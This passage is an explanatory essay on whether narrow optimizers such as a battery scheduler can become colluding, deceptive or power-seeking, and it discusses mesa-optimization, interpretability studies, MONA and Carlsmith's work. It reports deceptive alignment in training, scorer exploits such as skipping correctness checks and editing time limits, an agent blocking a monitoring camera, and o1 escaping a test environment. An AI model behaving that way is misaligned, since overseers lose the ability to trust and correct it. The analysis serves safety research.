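One weakness of the experiment by Calvano and colleagues is that the programs typically took about 850,000 periods to settle, nearly a century at one price an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a more modern learning method in a similar market and cut this to about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made price cuts unprofitable.

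Language models may avoid the long training period. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports experiments on whether agents built on such models reach similar outcomes when they set prices repeatedly. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that existing studies typically assume identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, whereas real firms use different models, instructions and information.

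Evidence also comes from real markets, including a study of German petrol stations that Frick summarizes. Average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station had. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "substantial" and cites further studies of online retail. Such data can't always show whether the algorithms learned to punish price cuts, made a statistical mistake or did something else.

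In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated a small grid with four competing generators whose bidding programs learned from experience. They looked for signs that the programs punished competitive bids and avoided bids that would raise their own profit only in the short run. In some cases the programs kept profits above the competitive level and showed signs of tacit collusion, while in others profits were high without clear evidence of collusion.

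Eschenbaum's study is the closest to the battery example because it covers grid batteries that bid through commercial software. Two systems, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the Australian battery capacity whose software provider is known. During the evening peak, batteries did not make profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of other batteries on the same software, even batteries owned by rival firms. This happened only when the provider controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Above 70%, there were too few separate owners to test for this.

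Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year. To check that the pattern wasn't a coincidence, he repeated the analysis with 500 similar groups of batteries on other software, and none explained the bids as well. The bids don't show how the software came to behave this way. A programmer might have written a rule with this effect, or the provider might have tuned the software on all its customers' combined results. Either way, checking a single battery's schedule against its storage limits would find nothing wrong.

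### Resetting state between runs

One remedy is to clear everything the solver has stored after each run. This helps when a long-term strategy depends on stored information, as it did for the pricing programs. To test for collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou repeat the training with very little memory and a very low discount rate. They treat a fall in prices as a sign that the high prices depended on having more memory and a higher discount rate.

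But a solver's past actions can affect its later runs even if it keeps no memory of them. In the dilemma against one's past self, the learner's previous move determines much of its reward, though the learner can't observe that move. Similarly, if a firm deletes its solver's files every night, rival traders can still remember what the battery did.

*Context swapping* deals with this by moving the learners instead. Krueger and colleagues ran several copies of the environment and rotated the learners through them, so the benefit of one learner's action went to the next learner to arrive. In the battery example, suppose the versions change regions every day and half of the previous day's schedules held energy back. A version that sells everything earns £60 half the time and £40 the other half, an average of £50, while one that holds energy back averages £40. Selection now favours selling everything,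 as the designers intended.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run.

In the recommender simulation, context swapping made no clear difference to how fast or how far users changed under population-based training, and it made learning harder for recommenders without the outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because the copies grew so different that a recommender that suited one audience no longer suited the next. Batteries could have the same problem if one region has mostly solar power and another has mostly wind. Rotation also wouldn't help if the same rivals watched every region.

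### Using data the solver did not influence

The firm can also remove the solver's effects from the data before using the data. *Parametric and Generative Forecasts of EPEX Day-Ahead Energy Market Curves* (2026) distinguishes the market price without a large storage operator from the price that results from the operator's actions. If the firm forecasts the price without the operator, it records a 6 p.m. sale at £65 as £70, and the solver stops switching between hours.

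This requires a good estimate of α. If engineers thought the battery lowered the price by only £2, they would record £67, which is still below the £68 at 7 p.m., and the switching would continue. They could improve the estimate by leaving the battery idle on randomly chosen days, but would lose the profit on those days. The data would still include any lasting effect that earlier schedules had on rivals.

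*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) covers a similar case, in which a model predicts what would happen if nobody were using it. Under certain conditions, retraining leaves this model unchanged, but its error in use isn't the lowest possible. A firm that wants its solver to leave the market's behaviour alone can accept the extra error, because the remaining improvement would come from influencing the outcome.

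Clean data protect the forecast, but the firm can still select a solver that holds energy back to influence its rivals. This can happen if the firm fits every version to clean data and then keeps the one with the highest measured profit.

### Limiting what the outer loop rewards

The firm can avoid this by testing every version on the same past days, using recorded prices that none of the versions affected. Each version then faces the same "yesterday" whatever it did on the day before, so selling everything beats holding energy back by £10 every time. No version can improve its result by influencing a later test.

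The disadvantage of testing on past prices is that it misses information contained in measured profits. With a mistake like the mistyped efficiency described earlier, every version would look profitable in the faulty model, and the loss would appear only in the accounts. The firm could use measured results to correct the equations for energy losses and storage limits without using them to rank the versions. Engineers would still have to check that a corrected equation doesn't bring in the effects they wanted to exclude, as happened when a profit function fitted to past results picked up the trader's overrides.

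Regulators could also restrict firms to an approved set of learning algorithms. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses whether the law should do this and how to enforce it, and describes families of algorithms that provably reach the competitive outcome of a single round. According to research that *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarizes, whether prices end up competitive also depends on whether an algorithm learns from the profits that other prices would have earned as well as from its actual profits.

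These limits are harder to apply when someone else runs the outer loop. A software supplier may compare versions of its solver across hundreds of customers' batteries, and owners may switch to whichever supplier reports the highest returns. Each owner would then receive a solver that plans one day at a time, but no record of the months of results the supplier used to choose it.

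## What if part of the solver is a learned optimizer?

An engineer can read the whole battery solver because it consists of two equations, a score, and a search. Many newer solvers also contain a neural network, which can guess a good plan faster than a search can find one. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs score well, without anyone writing its rules. The result could be a program that runs its own search.

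*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a learned optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*. A program counts as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap does its job of keeping water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

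### How a network could acquire its own objective

A learned optimizer involves two objectives. The *base objective* is the score that training uses to compare networks, and the *mesa-objective* is the standard the network uses to choose its outputs. Hubinger and colleagues relate them as follows:

- training picks the settings θ that maximize E[O_base(π_θ)];
- the network with settings θ follows the policy π_θ that maximizes E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

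The mesa-objective doesn't appear in the first line. Training scores networks by their outputs, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score even if their objectives differ.

Suppose that on every training day, the best battery schedule was to buy power at 3 a.m. and sell it at 6 p.m. Training could produce a network that maximizes profit, or one that maximizes how closely the schedule matches those times. If the price peak later moves to 8 p.m., only the profit-maximizing network will move the sale. Hubinger and colleagues call the time-matching network *pseudo-aligned*, because its objective agrees with the base objective, profit, on the training data but not elsewhere.

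The closed action set doesn't make training more likely to produce one network than the other, since both return the same permitted moves. A narrow interface limits how a component can pursue its objective, but doesn't determine the objective.

The most worrying case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a network scores well in training only so that training won't change its objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Only the first two of the five rounds are training. If the agent goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A in both training rounds, it can reach B in the remaining three.

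This requires an objective that extends past the next training update, some model of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. A network whose only input is 24 prices has little data from which to learn the last two. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a system could still learn about its training objective because doing so improves its score. An agent that forecasts technology shares might also read about AI in its data.

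### When would training produce an optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. There are N kinds of problem, each needing a different policy. Building a network that does x bits of its own searching costs f(x), and training divides the remaining bits among the N kinds. Each problem therefore receives

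(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and, for illustration, f(x), the optimization needed to produce x bits of search, is x². With four kinds of problem, the best network does two bits of search and gets 249 bits of ready-made tuning for each kind. With 40 kinds, it does 20 bits of search and gets only 15 bits of tuning for each kind. Variety favours search because a network that can search doesn't need a separate answer for every case.

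By this reasoning, restricting a system to one task makes a learned optimizer less likely but doesn't rule it out. Battery prices differ from day to day, but one short method, working backwards from midnight, solves every day's problem. Pressure to keep the network compact could favour learning that method. Hubinger and colleagues argued that memory between steps and tasks that require predicting people also make learned optimizers more likely, while building a search into the program reduces the need for them. They presented these claims as theory, and in 2019 they were certain that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned optimizers.

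### Three ways to use a learned component

A *search guide* is a network, trained only on past battery problems, that chooses which group of plans an exact solver examines next. In the earlier three-hour example, it might choose to start with plans that hold in the first hour. A bad choice slows the solver down, but it still returns the £50 plan because the ceilings come from the equations.

This protection disappears if the network also supplies the ceilings. Suppose it estimates that no plan starting with "hold" can earn more than £10. Once the solver has found the £20 plan that starts by charging, it will discard the £50 plan that starts with "hold". Even a network that only guides the search can affect the result when several plans tie, or when the firm stops the search early and uses the best plan found so far.

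A *direct planner* is a network that receives the prices and returns all 24 moves, with no separate search to correct them. A verifier can reject an impossible schedule, but the network still determines which permitted schedule the firm receives.

A *language-model proposer* writes candidates for a fixed program to score. Google DeepMind used this design in FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), where the candidates are computer programs. The process repeats four steps:

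1. Software puts some of the best programs so far into the model's prompt.
2. The model writes a new version.
3. The scorer runs the new program and measures the result.
4. The software stores the program with its score.

| | Search guide | Direct planner | Language-model proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can know | Patterns in past battery problems | The same, plus anything that affected the scores used in training | Much of what people have written, including about computers and AI |
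| What it can remember | Nothing between problems, unless engineers add storage | The same | Earlier candidates and scores that the software puts in its prompt |
| What it can express | An order for the search | One of 3²⁴ schedules | Almost any program, or only schedules if the scorer accepts nothing else |
| What decides the final plan | The exact search | The network | The scorer, from the candidates the model wrote |

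AlphaEvolve also shows how a domain can include the solver's own resources. Google DeepMind reported that one program AlphaEvolve produced improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, and another sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. People chose those tasks and benefit from the results, but the claim that nothing in the domain model represents the solver's computing power is much weaker for these tasks than for a battery.

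### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network considers future moves without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and chooses a move in one pass through them. The tests used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

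They ran three kinds of test:

- *Copying activations.* They took the network's internal numbers for one square from a slightly altered position and copied them into the original run. The square where the player's next move but one (counting the opponent's reply) would land mattered unusually often. In layer 10, changing it had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%.
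- *Cutting a connection.* One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.
- *Reading the plan.* A simple probe, a small model trained to read the network's activations, predicted where the future move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed 15% on a network with random settings.

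This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. It is weaker evidence of a learned optimizer, because Jenner and colleagues examined a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. They also selected puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely.

Look-ahead doesn't always control the move either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 chess puzzles, it had the right move partway through and then replaced it with another. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the later layers favoured quieter, safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from those preferences, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

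Finding a planning process inside a network doesn't establish that the process determines the output, because a preference elsewhere in the network can override it. This makes it harder to infer the network's objective from its internals.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good, so careless moves can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in simulator or search.

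Researchers trained probes to read the network's internal representation of where it would move and which way it would push each box. The probes revealed connected routes, which the network extended forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. It sometimes replaced a blocked route with another.

To test whether these plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activations to favour the long one. When they altered the last layer, the network walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. Random alterations of similar size led it to do so in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

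Whether this planning counts as optimization is less clear. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy in a similar network. But they found no sign that the network gave each plan a value and chose the plan with the highest, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search in that sense.

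*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, reached a stronger conclusion. It traced the plans to particular channels, which are grids of activations covering the board. Strong activation at a square represents a plan to push the box from that square in the channel's direction. Competing routes suppress each other until one wins. Clearing the stored contents of 59 such channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

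Taufeeque and colleagues call this network an agentic mesa-optimizer and argue that its learned values differ from its training reward. The reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the values in the channels don't count steps. The network still tends to take shorter routes, because they usually connect to a target sooner as the plan grows. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

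The mismatch is harmless and concerns only the game. None of these studies reports an aim beyond chess or Sokoban, but none tested for one, and a probe trained to find box directions will not detect an unrelated goal. In the 2025 study, 21 of the 96 channels had no clear meaning. The network has only ever received pictures of small Sokoban boards, which is a better reason to doubt that these channels hide a plan to escape than the lack of any such finding.

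### Walking in circles for extra computing time

One finding from Sokoban comes closer to gathering resources. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the network sometimes walks in circles before making an irreversible move. Its plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times, and further tests supported the explanation that it uses them to improve the plan.

The network performs a fixed amount of computation at each step, so a wasted step gives it more time to plan, even though the player can only move up, down, left or right and no tile on the board represents computing power. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and finishing a level adds 10. If we count only the step penalty and that bonus, a six-step delay is worthwhile when it raises the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points.

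The delay raises the score through a side channel, and training produced it without anyone listing it as an option. The evidence shows that training rewards the delay, but not that the network represents why the delay helps, knows it is a program, or wants a faster computer.

The example weakens one version of the argument for narrow solvers. Leaving computing power out of the game was not enough, because the training score came from actually playing, and playing gave the network more computation. A direct planner for the battery that returns its schedule after one fixed pass cannot take extra steps. If engineers let it run until it signalled that it was ready, and trained it only on profit, they should expect it to learn to take longer. They could prevent this by setting a fixed limit or penalizing the extra time in training.

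### When language models exploit the scorer

Language-model search loops have found flaws in their scorers. In 2025, Sakana AI announced large speed gains from its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to rewrite programs for graphics chips. After outside users questioned the results, the company reported that some programs had exploited a memory flaw in the scorer that let them skip the correctness check.

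The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues took precautions against similar exploits when they tried AlphaEvolve on a range of problems in 2025. One problem was to find the largest sofa that can turn a corner in a corridor. Checking the sofa only at certain moments could miss it passing through a wall in between, so they counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout.

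A flawed score could explain both cases, whatever the model's goal was. GenProg, the software-repair system described earlier, exploited its scorer without using a language model.

Sakana AI's earlier AI Scientist (2024), a system that writes and runs machine-learning experiments, came closer to power-seeking. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This would have given it more computing time, but only to finish its current task.

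To look for a wider aim, researchers would need behaviour that the score doesn't explain. Suppose the firm asks a language model for programs that schedule the battery, and tests each one on past days. Three programs might do something unexpected:

| What the program does | Effect on its score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the file of actual prices instead of using the forecast | Rises | A flawed score is enough to explain it |
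| Schedules normally and copies itself to another server at no measured cost | None | The score can't explain it, but a mistake could |
| Copies itself repeatedly, although this slows it down and costs it points | Falls | Stronger evidence of another aim, especially if it recurs in unrelated tasks |

The loop would discard the program that loses points, so researchers would miss the best evidence unless they kept and examined the rejected candidates too. The program that copies itself without losing points is more dangerous in practice, because it can tie for first place and reach the firm's computers.

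Engineers can reduce the danger by running candidate programs without network access and keeping the answers where those programs can't reach them. For the battery, a simpler option is to ask for schedules instead of programs. The model may contain just as much information about computers, but the scorer then receives 24 moves and has no instructions to run. The chess agents with computer access weren't limited to submitting moves.

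### Carlsmith's prerequisites as a checklist

Carlsmith lists conditions that an AI system must meet before it would seek power in the way that most worries safety researchers. They concern its agency (how it plans and acts), its motivation and its incentives. The table applies them to the three designs, assuming the language-model proposer writes programs.

| Condition | Search guide | Direct planner | Language-model proposer |
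|---|---|---|---|
| It can make and compare plans | Possible inside the network | Possible, as the Sokoban results suggest | Likely for capable models |
| Planning drives its behaviour | The exact search decides the plan | Possible, but other preferences may override planning | Uncertain, and may vary between prompts |
| Its later behaviour carries the plan out | No, if each problem starts afresh | No, if each problem starts afresh | Possible through stored programs |
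| It considers seeking power | Nothing in its data describes the option | The same, unless training includes people's reactions | It has the knowledge to consider it |
| It cares about later outcomes in the world | No evidence, and little reason to expect it | No evidence, but the score alone can't exclude it | Unknown, and could come from earlier training |
| Seeking power is its best option overall | Its output offers almost no opportunity | A schedule offers very little | Depends on what the programs can reach |

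Carlsmith separates *option control*, which limits what a system can do, from *motivation control*, which shapes its goals. A narrow interface is a form of option control. He thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on extreme cases of each and neglect combinations. For a search guide, most of the safety comes from option control. A language-model proposer needs more of both, because its knowledge and range of outputs are much wider.

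Carlsmith also warns that the agency conditions could arise in a model trained for a task that doesn't look agentic, such as predicting the next word. A system could acquire concern for the distant future by accident, for instance from a broad interpretation of an instruction to be harmless. The proposer's fixed scorer wouldn't remove a motive the model already had. But to act on that motive, the model would still need a plan worth attempting and some way to carry it out through its outputs.

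### Training with approval one step at a time

*Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or *MONA* (2025), is a training method meant to stop a system from learning a strategy spread over several steps that its overseer would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA gives it credit only for

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

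The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system can therefore learn to make useful preparations, but only ones whose value the overseer recognizes in advance.

Suppose a system first chooses when the trader will review the battery, then writes the schedule. If the review is at 3 a.m., when the trader is asleep, the system can hide overheating and record a higher profit. With invented values, the first decision receives the following credit:

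| Review time | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m. | £90 from the later schedule | £5 of approval |
| 3 a.m. | £100 from the later schedule | −£5 of approval |

Ordinary training favours the night-time review because it leads to a gain at the next step. MONA ignores that later gain, so the system has no reason to prepare for the deception.

In one experiment with MONA, an agent pushed boxes into a hole in a small simulated room monitored by a camera. The designers wanted the agent to deliver one box. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and deliver more, but with MONA it delivered only one. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training encouraged it to write tests that were too easy, and MONA avoided this. These results are encouraging, but they come from small environments with few steps.

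MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The MONA paper presents this as a tradeoff, since a one-step trick should be easier to find and fix than a strategy spread over many steps. But a direct planner produces the entire 24-hour schedule in one step, so MONA alone wouldn't remove the benefit of hiding a fault at 3 a.m.

An overseer could also use approval to give the planner a reason to leave the battery charged at midnight, by adding the expected value of a full battery to the score. This wouldn't require training the network on tomorrow's results. If the overseer got that value wrong, the planner would optimize for the wrong value. MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer can't recognize, and it isn't guaranteed to remove an aim that a language model acquired before this training.

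### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose that some of the most capable AI systems should not be agents. Their *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals to pursue in the world. One part would form theories about how the data arose, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Both would represent uncertainty, so the system could take several plausible theories into account at once. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

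A broad model of the world has been proposed as a guardrail for other AI systems. The firm could use the model to estimate the probability that a battery schedule will injure someone, and block the schedule if the estimate exceeds a limit. Unlike a verifier with three fixed rules, the model might connect a discharge at 2 p.m. with the electrician's appointment. It would need information about the appointment, and its estimates would have to be reliable for rare accidents, where there is little data to check them.

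The proposal was a research plan and did not show that a system with such broad knowledge can remain free of goals. Hubinger and colleagues' argument still applies, because training selects a predictor by its answers, and a learned optimizer with reason to imitate an honest predictor could give the same answers as one throughout training. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this through the training objective and the structure of the system. To test whether they had succeeded, researchers would need to look inside the system, but the methods that found plans in Sokoban worked because researchers already knew what a plan to push a box would look like.

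## Can many narrow runs add up to a long-horizon agent?

A person, a program or an AI agent can pursue a long-term goal by calling the battery solver every day and deciding what to do with the results. Repeated runs can have lasting effects that nobody planned, but here the caller does the planning. The caller and solver together may plan years ahead, even though each schedule still ends at midnight.

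### An agent that buys batteries

Suppose an AI agent manages a firm with ten batteries, and the agent's goal is for the firm to own twenty. Suppose also that each battery earns £100 a day when it follows the solver's schedule, and that a new one costs £100,000. The agent calls the solver once a day for each battery, saves the profits, and buys another battery whenever it can afford one.

With n batteries, it takes 1,000/n days to save for the next. Doubling the number therefore takes

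1,000 × (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19) ≈ 719 days

In that time the solver returns about 10,000 schedules, and none of them contains a purchase. If the owner told the agent to pay the profits to shareholders instead, the solver would return the same schedules for the same prices. The agent, rather than the solver, has the goal of expanding and decides to spend the money on batteries.

The solver still makes the agent more capable. If the agent instead used a simple rule that earned £90 a day, such as buying at 3 a.m. and selling at 6 p.m., the expansion would take 799 days, 80 more than with the solver. The agent therefore has a reason to stop an engineer from switching the solver off, although the solver itself does not.

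The agent can also steer the solver through its inputs. In the three-hour example, with prices of £50, £20 and £70, the best plan was to hold, charge, then discharge. If the agent enters £10 instead of £70 for the last hour, the solver still maximizes its score correctly, but the best plan is now to do nothing. The agent might do this to keep power off the market, so that its other batteries can sell at a higher price.

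Different callers can use the same schedules in very different ways. Suppose the firm's usual supplier refuses to sell it an eleventh battery:

| Caller | Where the goal of expanding comes from | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | The manager's own plans for the firm | The manager looks for another supplier or gives up |
| A short script that orders a battery whenever the account reaches £100,000 | One line of code | The script repeats the order or stops |
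| An AI agent with email and access to the bank account | Its instructions, and perhaps its training | The agent can look for another supplier, and may treat a spending limit as one more obstacle |

Inspecting the solver would not reveal which of these callers is using it.

### Carlsmith on short-horizon systems

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. It argues that systems with only short-term goals can sometimes produce long-term optimization that people could not achieve alone.

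Carlsmith's example is someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system suggests a plan, and then a next step each time circumstances change. It optimizes only for the reward the person gives for its latest suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to take control of that reward. If the person can recognize good steps but can't invent them, the system's best strategy is to suggest steps that actually lead towards the billion dollars. He suggests thinking of such a system as a succession of separate agents, each with a very short horizon.

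Carlsmith argues that the system considers the future only because the person rewards suggestions that take it into account, so the person supplies the long-term goal by judging each step. He is responding to the objection that anything able to steer events so precisely must have a dangerous long-term goal.

He lists four reasons why someone might accept all this and still be pessimistic:

- The most important tasks may be too hard for people even to check.
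- Developers may not have enough control over a system's goals to keep them short-term.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.
- Developers may get better results by training systems on long-term goals directly.

He softens some of these points. A system that can fool the person who checks its plans will probably produce plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for an AI takeover. And a system that people could misuse doesn't necessarily have dangerous goals of its own, since people could misuse a well-behaved AI too.

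The battery solver avoids the problems of checking and control better than Carlsmith's adviser does. Its score is a formula, so impressing people doesn't raise it, and an engineer chose the solver's horizon. But the solver is very easy to build into a long-term system, as the short script shows, and a firm may earn more by doing so.

Carlsmith thinks that short-term systems could do much useful safety research, such as finding bugs and running brief experiments, but that people may well train long-term systems anyway. He adds that developers may prefer to build a long-term agent out of components trained on shorter tasks, because training a system by trial and error to maximize a company's yearly profit, for example, would take a year per attempt.

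### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. The essay relies on Amdahl's law, which implies that if a person accounts for a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast.

Suppose the solver takes one minute per schedule and a trader takes nine minutes to review it. An infinitely fast solver would make the process only 11% faster, but dropping the review would make it ten times as fast. The delay hardly matters for one battery with a daily deadline, but with 300 batteries the reviews would take 45 hours of work a day, and the firm would have to hire more traders or use some schedules without review.

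People may also stop contributing much. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. The human players contributed a great deal at first, but by about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the switch to agents, but expects the pressure to switch to remain.

The essay also argues that agents reason better than tools because they can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

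This argument is convincing for problems where the solver's answer can still be improved. But once branch and bound has proved that a schedule is the best at the forecast prices, no agent can improve on it at those prices. An agent could earn more only by doing something else, such as finding a better forecast, revising the schedule during the day or buying batteries. The pressure Gwern describes therefore applies mainly to the software around the solver.

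Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion by considering what a very capable tool would recommend. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he argued that most plans would work better with the AI overseeing them, so a tool that ranks plans by their results would favour ones that bring people back for more advice. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he added that the AI may be the most powerful resource its user has, so the best plan for almost any goal might be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

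One commenter objected that Google Maps, when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. A good answer in the same discussion was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't prevent the plan itself from creating an agent. Each point is right about a different kind of tool. A route or a battery schedule can't include creating an agent, but a general planner's plan could if the firm asked it how to expand. Armstrong thought that tools worked well for finding routes but that agents would be much more useful for plans involving research and experiments.

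*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* uses a thought experiment to show how repeated calls to a model without goals could add up to an agent that pursues one. A user asks a language model for a better way to get paperclips. The model has no memory and no goal of obtaining paperclips, but it answers with a short program that would repeatedly call the model for ideas and act on them. The user decides not to run it. If someone did, the goal would be in the program and its prompts, and no single call to the model would need to have it. The post then speculates that the program could grow into something catastrophic. The setup it starts from is now common, because language agents consist largely of software that repeatedly calls a model.

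Companies are also building agents on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that users want them. It adds that engineers can't make AI systems into docile tools just by wanting to. That worry is reasonable for trained systems, but it doesn't apply to a solver whose search and score someone wrote by hand.

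### Can people stay in charge?

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can combine many AI services without handing over the choice of goals. One service might propose plans, others might criticize them, and people would decide which to use. In his view, agents are one kind of service that developers can build, and a collection of services need not become a single agent.

In the battery business, this could work with little delay. Doubling its size takes about 10,000 schedules but only ten purchases. If the owner must approve every purchase and takes a week each time, the expansion finishes at most ten weeks late, a delay of about 10%. Gwern's argument about slow people is therefore much weaker for rare, important decisions than for frequent small ones.

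However, the owner's approval has to be a real check on the agent. An owner who has approved nine purchases may sign the tenth without reading it. And if the agent can make payments alone, an instruction to ask first works only as long as the agent follows it. It would be safer for the bank to refuse any payment the owner hasn't signed.

Drexler doesn't dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated". His argument shows that people could keep control of a combination of services, but not that they will choose to.

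It also requires each service to be as limited as its description suggests. A system given a narrow task is not itself narrow if it has tools, memory and many steps in which to use them. For example, *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions a case in which o1, an OpenAI language model, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. An agent with general access to a computer would not be narrow either, even if its task were only to schedule the battery.

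### Does writing a hard plan take an agent?

Keeping people in charge may not help if the planner is dangerous before anyone uses its plan. A conversation in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents the view that the danger comes from the search itself. On this view, it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes catastrophic ones, so a system that only prints plans has the same problem as one that carries them out.

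In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Nate Soares argues that to succeed at long tasks in a surprising world, a system has to keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way. He calls this "wanting", without claiming that the system feels anything. Such a system may treat people's attempts to shut it down as another obstacle to get around.

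Many narrow runs could more plausibly add up to a long-horizon agent when nobody can write out the whole plan in advance. Suppose a research project needs ten experiments, each with five possible results. There are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) possible sequences of results, and some might call for ideas that nobody had at the start. The planner would need to see each result before suggesting the next experiment, or its plan would have to include a program that could do the same reasoning. Either way, the project needs something that keeps adapting towards its goal.

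Uncertain prices don't create the same difficulty for a battery. Suppose each hour's price can be low, medium or high, independently of the other hours. There are 3²⁴ possible sequences of prices in a day, but a complete set of instructions needs only 144 entries (24 hours × 3 prices × 2 charge levels), because the best next move depends only on the hour, the current price and the charge level. No price would require changing the model of how the battery works.

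Even for science, people dispute whether the planner must want the result. A system that can plan for one goal can often plan for the opposite goal when asked, which suggests it has an ability to plan that the user directs rather than a fixed aim of its own. Soares would reply that training probably gives a system different goals from the ones people asked for. Some tasks may also be safer to divide than others. For example, an AI system could design an engine to a written specification, while engineers build it, find the faults, deal with anything unexpected and revise the specification.

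A review posted under Soares's essay lists other ways to avoid a system that turns against people. The system might care more about acting with integrity than about finishing its task, or its drive to finish might not lead it to turn against people. Developers could also keep people involved instead of building systems that complete long tasks alone. These are possible in principle, but each would need evidence from real systems.

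The argument is much weaker for a scheduler, because a search can be hard without being broad. Scheduling 300 batteries that share a power line is far harder than scheduling one, but every plan still consists of charging, holding and discharging. A general science planner has to account for laboratories, money, computers and people, so its search can include plans that act on any of them.

The firm could move its scheduler in that direction by adding "buy a battery" to the action set. If the score counted two years of cash profit, the solver would buy nothing, because each £100,000 battery would earn only £73,000 in that time. If the score counted ten years, each battery would earn £365,000, and the solver would start to expand the business by buying them.
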